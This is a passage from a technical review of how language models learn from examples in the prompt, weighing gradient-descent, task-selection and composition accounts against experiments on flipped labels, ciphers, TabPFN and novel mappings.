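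Shen and colleagues also doubt that the hand-built weights resemble real ones. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is a weak argument, because von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match. Rotating the key and query matrices together fills in many of the zeros and leaves their product unchanged. Another complaint is that the construction includes the factor η/k, which depends on the number of examples, although the weights are fixed. This is a fair criticism of the construction, but it isn't a general obstacle, because the transformers that Garg and Akyürek trained worked on prompts of different lengths.

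Shen and colleagues' experiments on real models are more important. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from AGNews, a set of news stories sorted by topic, in ten different orders. The model's predictions varied much more with the order than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even when the fine-tuning used order-sensitive variants of gradient descent.

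This result rules out exact gradient descent as a description of what LLaMA-7B does, but it also counts against the simplest form of the selection view. If the examples are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities, and the product is the same in any order. A model that is sensitive to order therefore fits neither description well, so the result doesn't favour either view.

Shen and colleagues then compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on four text-classification datasets, using one to eight examples. In most cases in-context learning was more accurate and improved faster with more examples. The two methods also changed the model's next-word probabilities differently. With eight examples, fine-tuning reached only 42% accuracy on AGNews and 49% on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. It took 512 examples to reach 69% and 75%. Shen and colleagues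 suggest that the prompted model may be recognising the task and using what it had already learned about it.

For news topics and film reviews, that is probably right. Eight examples are far too few to teach anyone what makes a review positive, and the random-label experiments by Min and colleagues support this. But the comparison is weaker evidence against the learned-algorithm view in general. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, while on this view the model fits a much smaller function inside its activations. Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this by fine-tuning one matrix in a single layer, but they acknowledge that they couldn't search all the possible smaller models. They also accept that the claim they tested, that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for every pretrained transformer and every task, may be too strong.

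*The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports that in-context learning in language models behaves similarly to both gradient descent and nearest-neighbour classifiers trained on the same examples. One reason it can resemble both is that a single gradient step from zero weights predicts using a similarity-weighted sum of labels, much as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. Such comparisons therefore may not distinguish learning from looking up examples in the prompt.

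Dherin and colleagues found an equivalence between prompts and weight changes. The order objection does not apply to it, because it holds for any order of examples, but it also holds for untrained networks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the equivalence to more parts of the transformer and leaves studying models trained on language to future work.

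Another reply is to train on a wider range of functions. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on mixtures of families, such as ordinary regression, sparse regression, decision trees and small neural networks. The transformers learned new functions from each family about as well as models trained on that family alone. In one experiment the functions had ten coefficients, the first always either 3 or −3 and the other nine drawn from a normal distribution. The transformer's predictions almost exactly matched those of the ideal Bayesian predictor, which weighs the two possibilities for the first coefficient and estimates the other nine from the examples. Choosing between 3 and −3 is selection from a stored list, and estimating the other nine is fitting, but the same Bayesian formula does both. Panwar and colleagues conclude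 that a model need not recognise the task before solving it.

Other theorists describe the same ability as choosing an algorithm. *When Context Sticks* (2026) summarises a proof that a single transformer can choose between several fitting procedures based on the prompt's statistics. A model could have both abilities that the two views describe, and might rely mostly on selection for film reviews and mostly on fitting for a column of unfamiliar numbers.

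None of this settles what language models do. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) review open problems in statistics in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, and they still call the claim that each layer takes a gradient step a debated hypothesis. They add that most of the theory assumes an ideal Bayesian predictor or hand-built weights, with no guarantee that ordinary training would produce either.

### TabPFN

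In-context fitting also occurs on real-world problems, even if language models turn out to work differently. TabPFN is a transformer that makes predictions from tables, such as a spreadsheet with one patient per row and a diagnosis to predict. Most programs for this task train a new model on each table. TabPFN instead takes the labelled rows as in-context examples and predicts the missing labels in one forward pass, a single run through its layers, without changing its weights. The first version could only sort rows into categories. According to *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025), the version that Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* that year can also predict numbers, and its developers recommend it for tables of up to about 10,000 rows.

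TabPFN's pretraining used no real tables. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), the developers generated about 130 million synthetic datasets from randomly chosen structural causal models, which are sets of equations that specify how some variables determine others. They split each dataset's rows into two groups and trained the transformer to predict the labels of one group from the other. As in the regression experiments, the aim is to approximate the Bayesian prediction for any dataset from the training distribution, but here the family of datasets is far broader.

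*TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a later version, lists 98 published uses in health and the life sciences, including detecting pancreatic cancer early and staging liver fibrosis. The list shows that people use TabPFN on mappings that its weights can't contain, since none of its synthetic training columns had anything to do with blood markers or livers. Because it is a developer's list of successes, it can't show how often the method fails. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) reports that models of this kind often rival or beat boosted decision trees, which had long outperformed neural networks on tables. It also reports that their performance depends heavily on the number of examples, as one would expect if the examples supply the mapping.

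*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) explains that fitting in context moves computation from training to prediction, because the model has to process the whole table again each time it predicts, and the computation for attention grows with the square of the number of rows. Newer designs need less computation, and one of them, TabICL, handles tables with 500,000 rows.

TabPFN also depends on its prior. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) warns that a model pretrained on generic synthetic data may give biased predictions about people's choices, because choice data can have a structure that the pretraining didn't cover. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) found that further pretraining on real tables improved performance on 29 small datasets, so the synthetic data evidently lacked something useful. TabPFN also doesn't answer Shen and colleagues' point about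 language models, because its developers trained it specifically to predict from examples.

### New tasks and new families

Research on the learned-algorithm view has established that a transformer can fit the parameters of a task it has never seen, if its training covered that family of tasks. This extends beyond regression, and even beyond transformers. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation*, studied classification with a fixed number of examples in the prompt. They proved that as the number of pretraining tasks grows, a transformer's predicted probabilities can approach the correct ones at essentially the best possible rate. Under suitable assumptions, simpler networks without attention can do so too. But the proof assumes that the test tasks come from the same family as the pretraining tasks.

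It is harder to show that a model can acquire a new family in context. One of Garg and colleagues' results looks like a case of this. The transformer that they had trained on small neural networks could also learn linear functions, with an error of 0.34 after 20 examples and 0.01 after 100. However, those networks were built from the function max(0, *z*), and

w·x = max(0, w·x) − max(0, −w·x),

so every linear function is itself a small network of that kind. The linear functions were unusual members of the old family, not members of a new one.

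Panwar and colleagues report that transformers trained on a sufficiently diverse set of tasks generalised to classes of functions absent from pretraining. In some cases this ability appeared early in training and later faded. But they count linear functions with mostly zero coefficients as a different class from linear functions in general, because the priors differ, although both have the form *y* = *w*·*x*. By that standard, a new class need not involve a new kind of rule. Success within a trained family can't show whether a model can acquire a kind of rule that its training did not contain.

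## The view that new tasks are put together from known ones

Suppose a prompt contains 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then asks for 3+3. Hardly any text uses this arithmetic, so a model is unlikely to have stored it as a task. But both of its steps, ordinary addition and then adding one, are common. On the composition view, a model that answers 7 has used the examples to select a combination of tasks it learned in training.

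Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, tested this view against the other two. If S is the set of tasks a model learned in pretraining, and *a* ∘ *b* means doing *b* and then *a*, their three hypotheses are:

- Task selection: the model can perform a task from examples only if the task is in S.
- Meta-learning: pretraining gave the model a learning algorithm, which can learn tasks outside S directly from the examples.
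- Structured task selection: the model can perform the tasks in S*, which contains S and every chain of tasks from S, such as *a* ∘ *b* or *a* ∘ *b* ∘ *c*.

They say that their formal version is incomplete. In it, meta-learning only means that the model generalises to some tasks outside S. Structured selection implies this too, because S* includes new combinations. These two hypotheses therefore differ in how the model performs a new task, and can't be distinguished by whether it succeeds on new tasks.

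### Altered labels and altered inputs

To test task selection, Li and colleagues changed the labels on product reviews, film reviews and news stories. They replaced "positive" and "negative" with "por" and "Ne", fragments of lorem ipsum filler text. LLaMA2-70B scored near chance with few examples but above 80% with more, and on film reviews and news it matched its score with the normal labels. Even the 7-billion-weight version scored well above chance.

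This counts against strict task selection, as does earlier work by Pan and colleagues with abstract labels. But the model didn't have to learn much. If it can already tell good reviews from bad ones, there are only two ways to match two nonsense words to them, so the examples need to supply just one bit of information.

To test meta-learning, Li and colleagues kept the labels unchanged and transformed the inputs by a fixed rule, including the words "Review" and "Sentiment" in the template. LLaMA2-70B scored at or below chance, even when the examples filled its whole context window. To check that the task was learnable, they trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on the same examples, using only counts of the tokens in each text. It averaged about 50%, compared with 41% for guessing (two of the datasets have two classes and the third has four). They argued that the task with altered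 labels and the task with altered inputs are essentially the same, so a learning algorithm should manage both. They concluded that the model had not used such an algorithm to learn the altered labels.

That conclusion follows only for a learner that treats words as arbitrary symbols. Logistic regression on token counts is such a learner, since renaming all the tokens makes no difference to it. An English speaker knows what the words mean, and so could learn from a few dozen labelled film reviews, but would probably do badly too if the reviews were written in an unknown cipher. The baseline beat guessing by only nine points, so the examples apparently contained little that a learner could use without knowing what the words meant.

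A learning algorithm can also depend on representations from pretraining. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, trained small transformers on problems of the form

y = w·Φ(x) + noise,

where Φ is a fixed neural network that is the same in every prompt and *w* is new each time. The lower layers of the trained transformers computed Φ, and the upper layers fitted *w* by something close to ridge regression. The upper layers could do nearly optimal regression even when Guo and colleagues tested them almost in isolation.

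Suppose someone scrambles the inputs with a rule *h*. The correct output for a scrambled input *x* is *w*·Φ(h⁻¹(x)), which is generally not a linear function of Φ(x). The regression in the upper layers would then fail even though the algorithm was intact. Guo and colleagues didn't run this test, but their models show that a model can fail on altered inputs and still have a learning algorithm. Li and colleagues' result does show that LLaMA2 can't learn from every text, since a classifier that only counts tokens did better.

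In principle, a model could first work out what the altered words mean. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested models on a much easier version of this task. They assigned common words to positions on a hidden grid and showed models a random walk across it, followed by examples of a rule such as "move two down". In open models with up to 27 billion weights, the internal representations of the words came to reflect the grid. But accuracy on the rule was only about 40% on a four-by-four grid, and lower on most other layouts. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some of the models exceeded 75%. Frontier reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps, had only partial success without the coordinates. Given this difficulty with 16 words, it is unsurprising that LLaMA2 couldn't relearn the vocabulary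 of film reviews.

In another argument against meta-learning, Li and colleagues gave LLaMA2-70B only the original labels paired with random replacements and compared its scores with those of linear regression on the same pairs. On DBpedia, a dataset with 14 categories, the two sets of scores did not correlate. However, linear regression's scores barely varied from their average of 99.9%, so there was almost nothing for the model's scores to correlate with.

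### Looking for the parts

If a model handles altered labels by judging the review and then translating the label, its skill at translating labels should predict its skill at the whole task. Li and colleagues tested this with 500 random mappings from labels to tokens. The correlation between the two skills was 0.34 to 0.42, so one accounts for about 12–18% of the variation in the other. This correlation could also arise without composition, because both tasks end in the same unusual tokens, and a token that is hard for the model to produce would lower both scores.

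Familiar mappings were easier than random ones. On DBpedia, LLaMA2-70B scored 96% when labels were replaced with synonyms, 85% with antonyms and 60% with random tokens. This fits the composition view, though any learner with sensible expectations would also do better with synonyms.

Li and colleagues then suggested that mappings which look random may be chains of familiar ones. "Company" leads to "firm", which as an adjective leads to "adamant". By repeating such steps, they got from "positive" to "tang" and from "negative" to "or". The model still scored above 90% on mappings like this, but it had scored 93% with random replacements for the same two labels, so the result isn't evidence that it used the chain. The suggestion also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If enough synonyms connect almost any two words, S* contains almost any relabelling, and no success with strange labels could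 count against the hypothesis. All these experiments used a single family of models, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

The arithmetic at the start of this section provides better evidence. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) call it off-by-one addition in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*. All six language models they tested could learn it from examples. In the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2, they traced the extra "+1" to a small group of attention heads. The model scored 86% with 16 examples. When they replaced the output of six of these heads with what the same heads produce during ordinary addition, it scored 0% on the new task and 100% on ordinary addition. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect. This is what we would expect if the model adds first and then applies a separate step. Ye and colleagues found the same mechanism in base-8 addition and the Caesar cipher.

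Models are much less reliable at composition in general. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked at cases where a model could do each of two steps separately. Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, still failed the combination in 39% of them, and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, failed in 18%. Even a correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. When a smaller Llama 3 correctly gave a word's antonym in Spanish, they found the English antonym inside the model before the translation, but when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director.

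Including examples of single operations in a prompt can make a model worse at combining them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, used made-up symbols for simple operations, such as replacing two words with their opposites or swapping them. They gave 12 open models examples of each operation alone and of both together. More examples of the combination raised accuracy on it, but more examples of the single operations usually lowered it. The models often performed only one of the two operations. Training seems to matter, since *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on prompts that present the subtasks first could do the combined task without any examples of it.

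Even training aimed at composition may not produce it. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, tested small networks trained to infer the rules of a new artificial language from examples. Some tests used chains that alternated two rules, such as *f*, then *g*, then *f* again. The transformer answered the inner part and the final step correctly at least 98.8% of the time when asked each separately, but it scored 0% or 2.6% on the full chains, depending on which rule came first. It had practised both kinds of rule, and sequences of that length, in training.

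### Why a few examples could be enough

Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, explain how next-word prediction could produce this ability. They assume that a grammar generates text by combining operations, such as "give the capital of *x*" or "repeat this for several countries", whereas Xie and colleagues assumed a fixed set of concepts. Each text's description is a tree that records which operations produced it, and D is the number of nodes in the tree. The prior probability of a description falls at most exponentially with its length, so even a combination that never occurred in training has some probability, and simple combinations have more.

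Their first theorem concerns an ideal predictor that knows this distribution. Over prompts with zero, one, two and so on up to *k* − 1 examples, the expected total number of wrong answers is at most a constant times

Rₖ + D,

where D is the description length of the task and Rₖ measures how much longer a description gets when an operation repeats *k* times. Languages have cheap ways to repeat an operation, such as lists. If Rₖ grows more slowly than *k*, the error rate goes to zero.

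A simpler case shows why the number of errors has a limit. Suppose a predictor starts with equal weight on a million combinations, the examples have no noise, and it always gives the answer with the most weight behind it. Whenever it is wrong, the combinations that gave the right answer had at most half of the remaining weight, so seeing the right answer rules out at least half of that weight. Twenty mistakes would leave less than a millionth of the original weight, but the true combination is never ruled out and always keeps its millionth, so the predictor can make at most 19 mistakes.

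Real transformers may not behave like the ideal predictor, so Hahn and Goyal trained some with 14 to 85 million weights on text from small random programs. The programs used ten functions on 30 objects, but two particular functions never appeared in the same program. The trained models could still combine these two with little loss of accuracy when the prompt showed all the objects involved. Even the largest model failed when it had to apply one function to the unseen output of the other, but the smallest succeeded if the prompts included that intermediate object before the answer.

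Their second theorem offers an explanation. When the intermediate step is written out, the bound for each step depends on the description length of one function rather than that of the whole combination. The step has to come before the answer, because a model that answers first and then explains must still solve the whole task at once.

### Tasks with a prior of zero

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, start from the problem in the tripling example, that examples can never select a task with a prior of zero. They point out that a model can still carry out such a task if someone splits it into steps that each have a positive prior. At each step, the model gets examples of that step alone and has to identify only a familiar subtask. With *k* examples, the error in the final prediction is at most

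Σⱼ (βⱼ exp(−αⱼk) + εⱼ),

where the sum runs over the steps. Here αⱼ is the rate at which examples distinguish the right subtask from its rivals, βⱼ covers difficulties that don't depend on the number of examples, and εⱼ is the gap between the real model and the ideal Bayesian predictor.

For example, suppose three steps have β = 1 and ε = 0.01, and α is 1 for two of them and 0.1 for the third. With 20 examples, the bound is about 0.17, and the third step contributes nearly all of it. With 60 examples, the bound drops to about 0.03. Most of that comes from the ε terms, which more examples may not reduce.

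Tong and colleagues tested plans for seven-digit addition on a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion weights. A plan that required additions the model couldn't do reliably gave worse results than asking for the answer directly. The bound is, as they say, a standard way of adding up errors. It assumes that the plan is given and that the examples show every intermediate result. It explains how a model can execute a new combination, but not how it could discover one from inputs and final outputs, which the composition view must explain for a prompt like 1+1=3.

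### A million combinations

A model with 100 stored parts could form 100³, or one million, ordered chains of three. Some chains give the same mapping, since adding two and then three is the same as adding three and then two, but there may still be far more distinct tasks than the model saw in training.

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* that a learner needs to train on few of these tasks. If D is now the number of parts, rather than a description length, and T is the length of a chain, their theorem requires about D ln(100DT) randomly chosen training tasks. With D = 100 and T = 3, there are a million possible chains and the requirement is about 1,031 tasks. The learner has to meet every part at every position. After *n* tasks, the chance that it has missed a given part at a given position is at most exp(−n/D),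 which is 1/(100DT) at the required *n*. Since there are DT pairs of part and position, the chance of missing any of them is at most 1%.

The theorem shows that a suitable learner exists, not that a transformer is one, and the examples again include the result of each step. Abedsoltan and colleagues did test transformers, using 45 tasks of the same form that each asked whether two particular bits out of ten were equal. They trained the transformers on some of the tasks and withheld the rest. When the steps were written out, accuracy on the withheld tasks became nearly perfect as the number of training tasks grew, but without the steps it stayed close to chance. A badly chosen training set could also prevent generalisation even if it contained nearly all the tasks.

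Li and colleagues call choosing a chain "selection". In *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference*, Bakermans, Tano and colleagues (2025) built a model that stores reusable components and infers how to combine them from as little as one example, without changing its parameters. They call this learning a new task. The two groups disagree mostly about words. Picking one of three stored tasks takes at most 1.6 bits of information from the examples, while picking one of a million equally likely chains takes about 20. Estimating a slope to one of a thousand possible values, which most people would call learning, takes about ten. The chosen chain also need not have existed in the model before the prompt, so it meets the further condition for learning, which is success on a mapping that pretraining did not supply.

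The remaining difference is in tasks that need an operation that is neither in S nor a combination of things in S. The composition view predicts that no number of examples will help with such a task, whereas a learning algorithm might still find the operation. If the stored parts are basic enough to build any computation, S* includes every computable task, and this difference disappears too. Nobody has a list of the parts stored in a large language model, so researchers who want to test the prediction have to design mappings that pretraining is very unlikely to have supplied.

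## Testing with input-output mappings the model cannot have stored

If a mapping was absent from a model's training data, and the model can apply it after seeing examples, then the model learned it from the examples. This is the most direct test of whether in-context learning deserves its name. The difficulty lies in the word "absent", because a mapping can be new in one respect and familiar in every other. It helps to separate four grades of novelty:

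- New label names: the model can already tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the prompt calls them "foo" and "bar".
- A new pairing: the inputs and the labels are both familiar, but the prompt joins them in an unfamiliar way, for example by labelling good reviews "negative".
- New parameters in a known family: the form of the rule is familiar but its values are not, as with a straight line of unknown slope.
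- A new family: the form of the rule was itself missing from training.

The grades overlap a little. A new letter cipher consists of 26 new pairings, but a model may have trained on other ciphers, so the new cipher belongs in the grade for new parameters.

### Letter ciphers

A letter-substitution cipher chosen at random is almost certainly new to any model. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ such ciphers, and even a model with a trillion 16-bit weights has only one bit of storage for every 25 trillion of them.

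Suppose a prompt encodes "cat" as "qhz" and "dog" as "mbw", and the model has to encode "coat". The answer is "qbhz", and nothing in the weights could have linked *c* with *q*. But if the model has stored the family "letter substitution", in which each letter has one fixed substitute, it only has to fill in the table from the prompt. The same two examples are almost useless for "sun", because none of its letters has appeared. Ruling out the six substitutes already in use leaves a 1 in 20 chance of guessing the code for *s*. Under the Caesar cipher, two words were enough to encode "sun", because a single number determines the whole table.

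A cipher's complete substitution table contains log₂(26!), or about 88 bits, while a slope estimated to one of a thousand values contains about ten. Measured in bits, the cipher requires far more learning, but the model can fill in the table just by looking up letters in the prompt. It has to work out the slope, which appears nowhere in the prompt. Success on a new cipher proves that the content of the mapping came from the examples, which rules out selection from a list of stored ciphers. The model may still have selected the substitution-cipher family from what it had stored and looked up the letter pairs in the prompt.

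### New names for familiar classes

Pan and colleagues tried to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They defined recognition as what a model can do when it is shown the inputs and the labels but not which label belongs to which input. Their 16 classification datasets covered sentiment, toxicity, topic, stance, and whether one sentence paraphrases or follows from another. They tested GPT-3 and two open model families, LLaMA and OPT, with models ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights.

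Pan and colleagues gave each model three kinds of prompt. Gold prompts had the correct labels, and random prompts had labels drawn at random from the usual set. Abstract prompts replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and left out any wording that described the task. The researchers noticed that even "0" is associated with "negative", so they reassigned these labels at random for every prompt. A model that doesn't use the input-label pairings can then do no better than chance, so any higher score shows that the pairings mattered.

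With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat with larger models and with more examples in the prompt. Even the smallest GPT-3 scored about ten points above chance with eight of these examples. With abstract labels, small models hardly benefited from more examples, but large ones improved steeply. With 16 abstract-label examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models scored as well as they did with gold labels, while LLaMA-65B scored slightly below its gold-label result. The improvement was smaller for judging whether one sentence follows from another than for classifying sentiment.

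Large models evidently use the input-label pairings, which the random-label experiment by Min and colleagues could not have shown. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, also found that random labels do more harm than that experiment suggested. They measured the probability a model gives the right label, which can fall while accuracy barely changes. With random labels, this probability fell for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all nine of their datasets.

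However, Pan and colleagues conceded that models may relate the abstract labels to concepts from pretraining, which could make this "an advanced form of 'task recognition'". The examples only had to show which distinction mattered and which symbol stood for each side of it, as with the nonsense labels Li and colleagues used.

Other researchers have looked for signs that recognition and learning are separate abilities. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, repeated the three conditions on checkpoints from the training of open models. Between checkpoints, accuracy with random labels often rose while accuracy with abstract labels fell, or the reverse, and they concluded that the two abilities compete. In some models this happened more than half the time, but two unrelated noisy scores would also move in opposite directions about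 half the time. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies a separate group of attention heads for each ability. Even if the groups are distinct, this doesn't show how much the "learning" heads have to learn.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, come closest to answering this. They gave three open models with 3 to 4 billion weights up to twelve sentences labelled with arbitrary words, and traced how the labels reached the answer. In the middle layers, attention heads copied the class of each sentence into the model's internal state at the label that followed it. When the model reached the new sentence, heads in later layers compared its class with the stored classes and copied the matching labels. Replacing an example sentence with one from the other class changed the prediction, while replacing it with a different sentence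 from the same class had little effect.

This is prompt lookup in which the key is a class the model already computes. When the models didn't compute the class, they had nothing to match, and they never followed rules about word parity, the third letter of a word or digits, however many examples the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao inserted the missing class into the label positions by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the models could look up a label and lacked only the class. Larger models probably compute more classes and would fail on fewer rules. But the experiment supports Pan and colleagues' concession, since the examples supplied names for distinctions the models could already make.

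### Labels that contradict training

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, reversed the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was marked "negative" and vice versa. They gave 16 examples per class and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that fully adopted the reversal would score 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, and Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Smaller models' scores barely changed, and those of the original GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance.

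Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was better than PaLM at using "foo" and "bar" as labels, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. But it never followed flipped labels more often than chance. The tuning apparently made the model better at using new labels and also more reliant on the usual meanings of familiar ones.

Flipped labels contain no more information than labels like "foo" and "bar", and saying the opposite is a familiar task. They are harder to follow because training has led the model to expect the ordinary labels. Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how much harder they should be. Suppose a model starts out a thousand times more confident in the ordinary labelling than in the flipped one, and each flipped example is nine times as probable under the flipped labelling (0.9 against 0.1). The flipped labelling is then ahead by 6.6 to 1 after four examples and by about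 43,000 to 1 after eight. A strong prior should therefore delay the switch by a few examples and have almost no effect after that.

Kossen and colleagues found that the labels' usual meanings still affected predictions when they gave Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models as many examples as would fit in the prompt. The models learned to predict flipped labels better than chance, but their confidence levelled off well below what they reached with ordinary labels. When the labels were "A" and "B", the models learned either assignment about equally easily. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference later. Kossen and colleagues therefore dispute the claims by Wei and colleagues that large models can override what they learned in pretraining and that small models ignore flipped labels. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, because a model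 can pick the flipped label most of the time and still be unsure of it.

Kossen and colleagues also switched the labelling partway through a prompt. Once the models had seen equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples, their predictions favoured whichever labelling had come last. This may help explain the plateau. If only the last four examples counted in the calculation above, the odds would stay at 6.6 to 1 however long the prompt. Favouring recent examples is sensible for a learner that expects the rule to change, but it prevents evidence from accumulating as it does in the simple Bayesian model.

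Newer small models still tend to give near-even odds when the labels are flipped. Gao and Gao separated how much of a model's preference came from the examples and how much came from the meaning of the label words. In Qwen3-4B the two were almost equally strong. They added up to odds of about 220 to 1 for the right answer with ordinary labels, but nearly cancelled with flipped labels, leaving odds of about 1.4 to 1 for the answer that matched the examples.

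*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that about 52% of small models' predictions followed inverted labels on two sentiment datasets, which is close to chance. It also reports that the models overrode the usual meaning in 0% of cases, but no other result was possible, because the metric counts predictions that match both the true label and the inverted one, and there were only two classes. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports more success with models of similar size. All the models it tested learned flipped labels, including two with just over a billion weights built wholly or partly from state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

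*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested the Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text and have up to 235 billion weights. Examples helped when a picture conflicted with the answer that training favoured, and the larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples. But the right answer is visible in the picture, so the examples may teach a model to rely on the image, which is easier than learning a mapping that only the examples contain.

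A model can also override a habit very quickly if the alternative is another task it has stored. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) describes a small demonstration in which the prompt gave "7 - 4 = 11" and "5 - 2 = 7" and asked for 8 − 3. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all answered 11, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 5. Two examples were enough to make the newer models treat the minus sign as a plus, which was a new use of the sign but relied on addition, a task they could already do.

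*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) tries to explain why models easily learn arbitrary pairs, such as A → 1, but have trouble learning false ones, such as Eiffel Tower → Rome. Kim proposes that a model represents the type of task separately from the particular pairs. Kim took internal activity from a prompt that matched names with foods and inserted it into one that matched names with sports. The predictions shifted towards foods every time. Transferring a specific pair, such as Tim → basketball, worked only 62% of the time. Kim argues that models learn arbitrary pairs because no prior knowledge interferes, whereas strong prior knowledge leads them to attend to the wrong example.

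The evidence for the second half of this claim is weak. Kim's error analysis covers only 11 failures by a single model with 1.3 billion parameters. One part of the paper gives success rates of 83.3% for strong priors and 41.7% for weak ones, and another part swaps the two figures. Kim also measures prior knowledge mainly by how probable the correct answer is without any examples, so a strong prior often favours the correct answer. The first half has better support. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned arbitrary labels faster than flipped ones, and Wei and colleagues almost always got higher scores with arbitrary labels than with flipped ones.

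### New parameters in a known family

Kossen and colleagues also devised a task that no training corpus could have contained. They collected private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who wrote each one. All but one of the models beat guessing, and Llama 2 improved with size and with more examples. Kossen and colleagues call the task truly novel, while allowing that a model might have a general notion of identifying authors. A model would also have learned in training which kinds of features tell writers apart, such as punctuation and sentence length. The new part of the task was which habits belonged to which of these two people, and a model could only have got that from the examples in the prompt.

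Wei and colleagues used a task without words. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and its label depended on whether a hidden linear function of those numbers was above a threshold. With 32 labelled points in the prompt, the largest of OpenAI's Codex models reached 69% accuracy, 19 points better than guessing, while the smaller ones beat guessing by no more than nine points. The model cannot have stored the particular boundary. But the result doesn't show that it fitted a linear rule, because 69% is far below the accuracy the correct boundary would give, and copying the labels of nearby points would also beat guessing.

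Abstract labels leave the inputs readable, so a model can still recognise the task from the inputs. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) therefore applied the cipher idea to words in *ICL CIPHERS*, replacing a fraction of the vocabulary with other words of similar frequency. In one version, each replaced word always had the same substitute, so "school" became "apple" wherever it appeared. In the other, they drew a new substitute every time, so there was no consistent mapping to work out. Any advantage for the consistent version must come from the pattern of substitutions.

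With 20 examples, the consistent version gave higher accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The differences ranged from a loss of half a point to a gain of 9.5 points. Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.6 points on Amazon reviews with 20 examples and 10.1 with 50. Llama 3.1 70B did not gain more.

The advantage need not come from decoding the words. If "today" always replaces "love", "today” will mostly appear in positive reviews, and a model could connect it with the positive label without decoding it. Fang and colleagues made this easier by choosing examples that contained the substituted words from the test input. Their best result for Qwen2.5 was on a different kind of task, choosing the right ending for a passage, where a word's link with a label is little help. But a consistent cipher also preserves repetition, so a word shared by the passage and the correct ending is still shared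 after encoding. Fang and colleagues searched the models' internal states for the original words and found only weak signs of decoding. Their experiment shows that models use regularities that exist only in the prompt, but not that they recover the cipher.

Models can do much better when their training prepares them for the family of mappings. In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million weights on puzzles in the style of ARC, a benchmark in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule. After training, they generated tasks that each used a fresh permutation of colours, so that red might become blue and blue become green. The model had to recolour new sequences by the same permutation. It got all 96 outputs right, in tasks with two to eight colours.

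Eight colours have only 40,320 permutations, so counting alone can't rule out, as it can for letters, that a particular one occurred in training. Still, the model is much more likely to have filled in a table from the prompt than to have memorised thousands of them. But the procedure was not fully general. In another experiment, the examples swapped two colours in a three-by-three pattern. The model solved all 24 cases with one arrangement of colours, but only one in 24 with each of two others. When it also had to move the pattern, it solved none of 72. A swap is itself a permutation of colours, so a model with a general method for filling in colour tables would have handled it easily.

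### Right answers without the right rule

So far, success has meant correct predictions. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, asked whether models that predict well have also found the rule. They described objects by seven or eight attributes, each of which could be low, medium or high. A hidden rule set conditions on a few of these attributes and required all of the conditions, at least one, or at least some number *m* to hold. Liu and colleagues put 100 or 200 labelled objects in each prompt and checked that only one possible rule fit them.

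The examples contained more than enough information to identify the rule. If three of seven attributes matter and each can have six different restrictions, there are 35 × 6³ = 7,560 rules that require all three conditions. Identifying one of them takes about 13 bits, and a single prompt had at least 100 labels.

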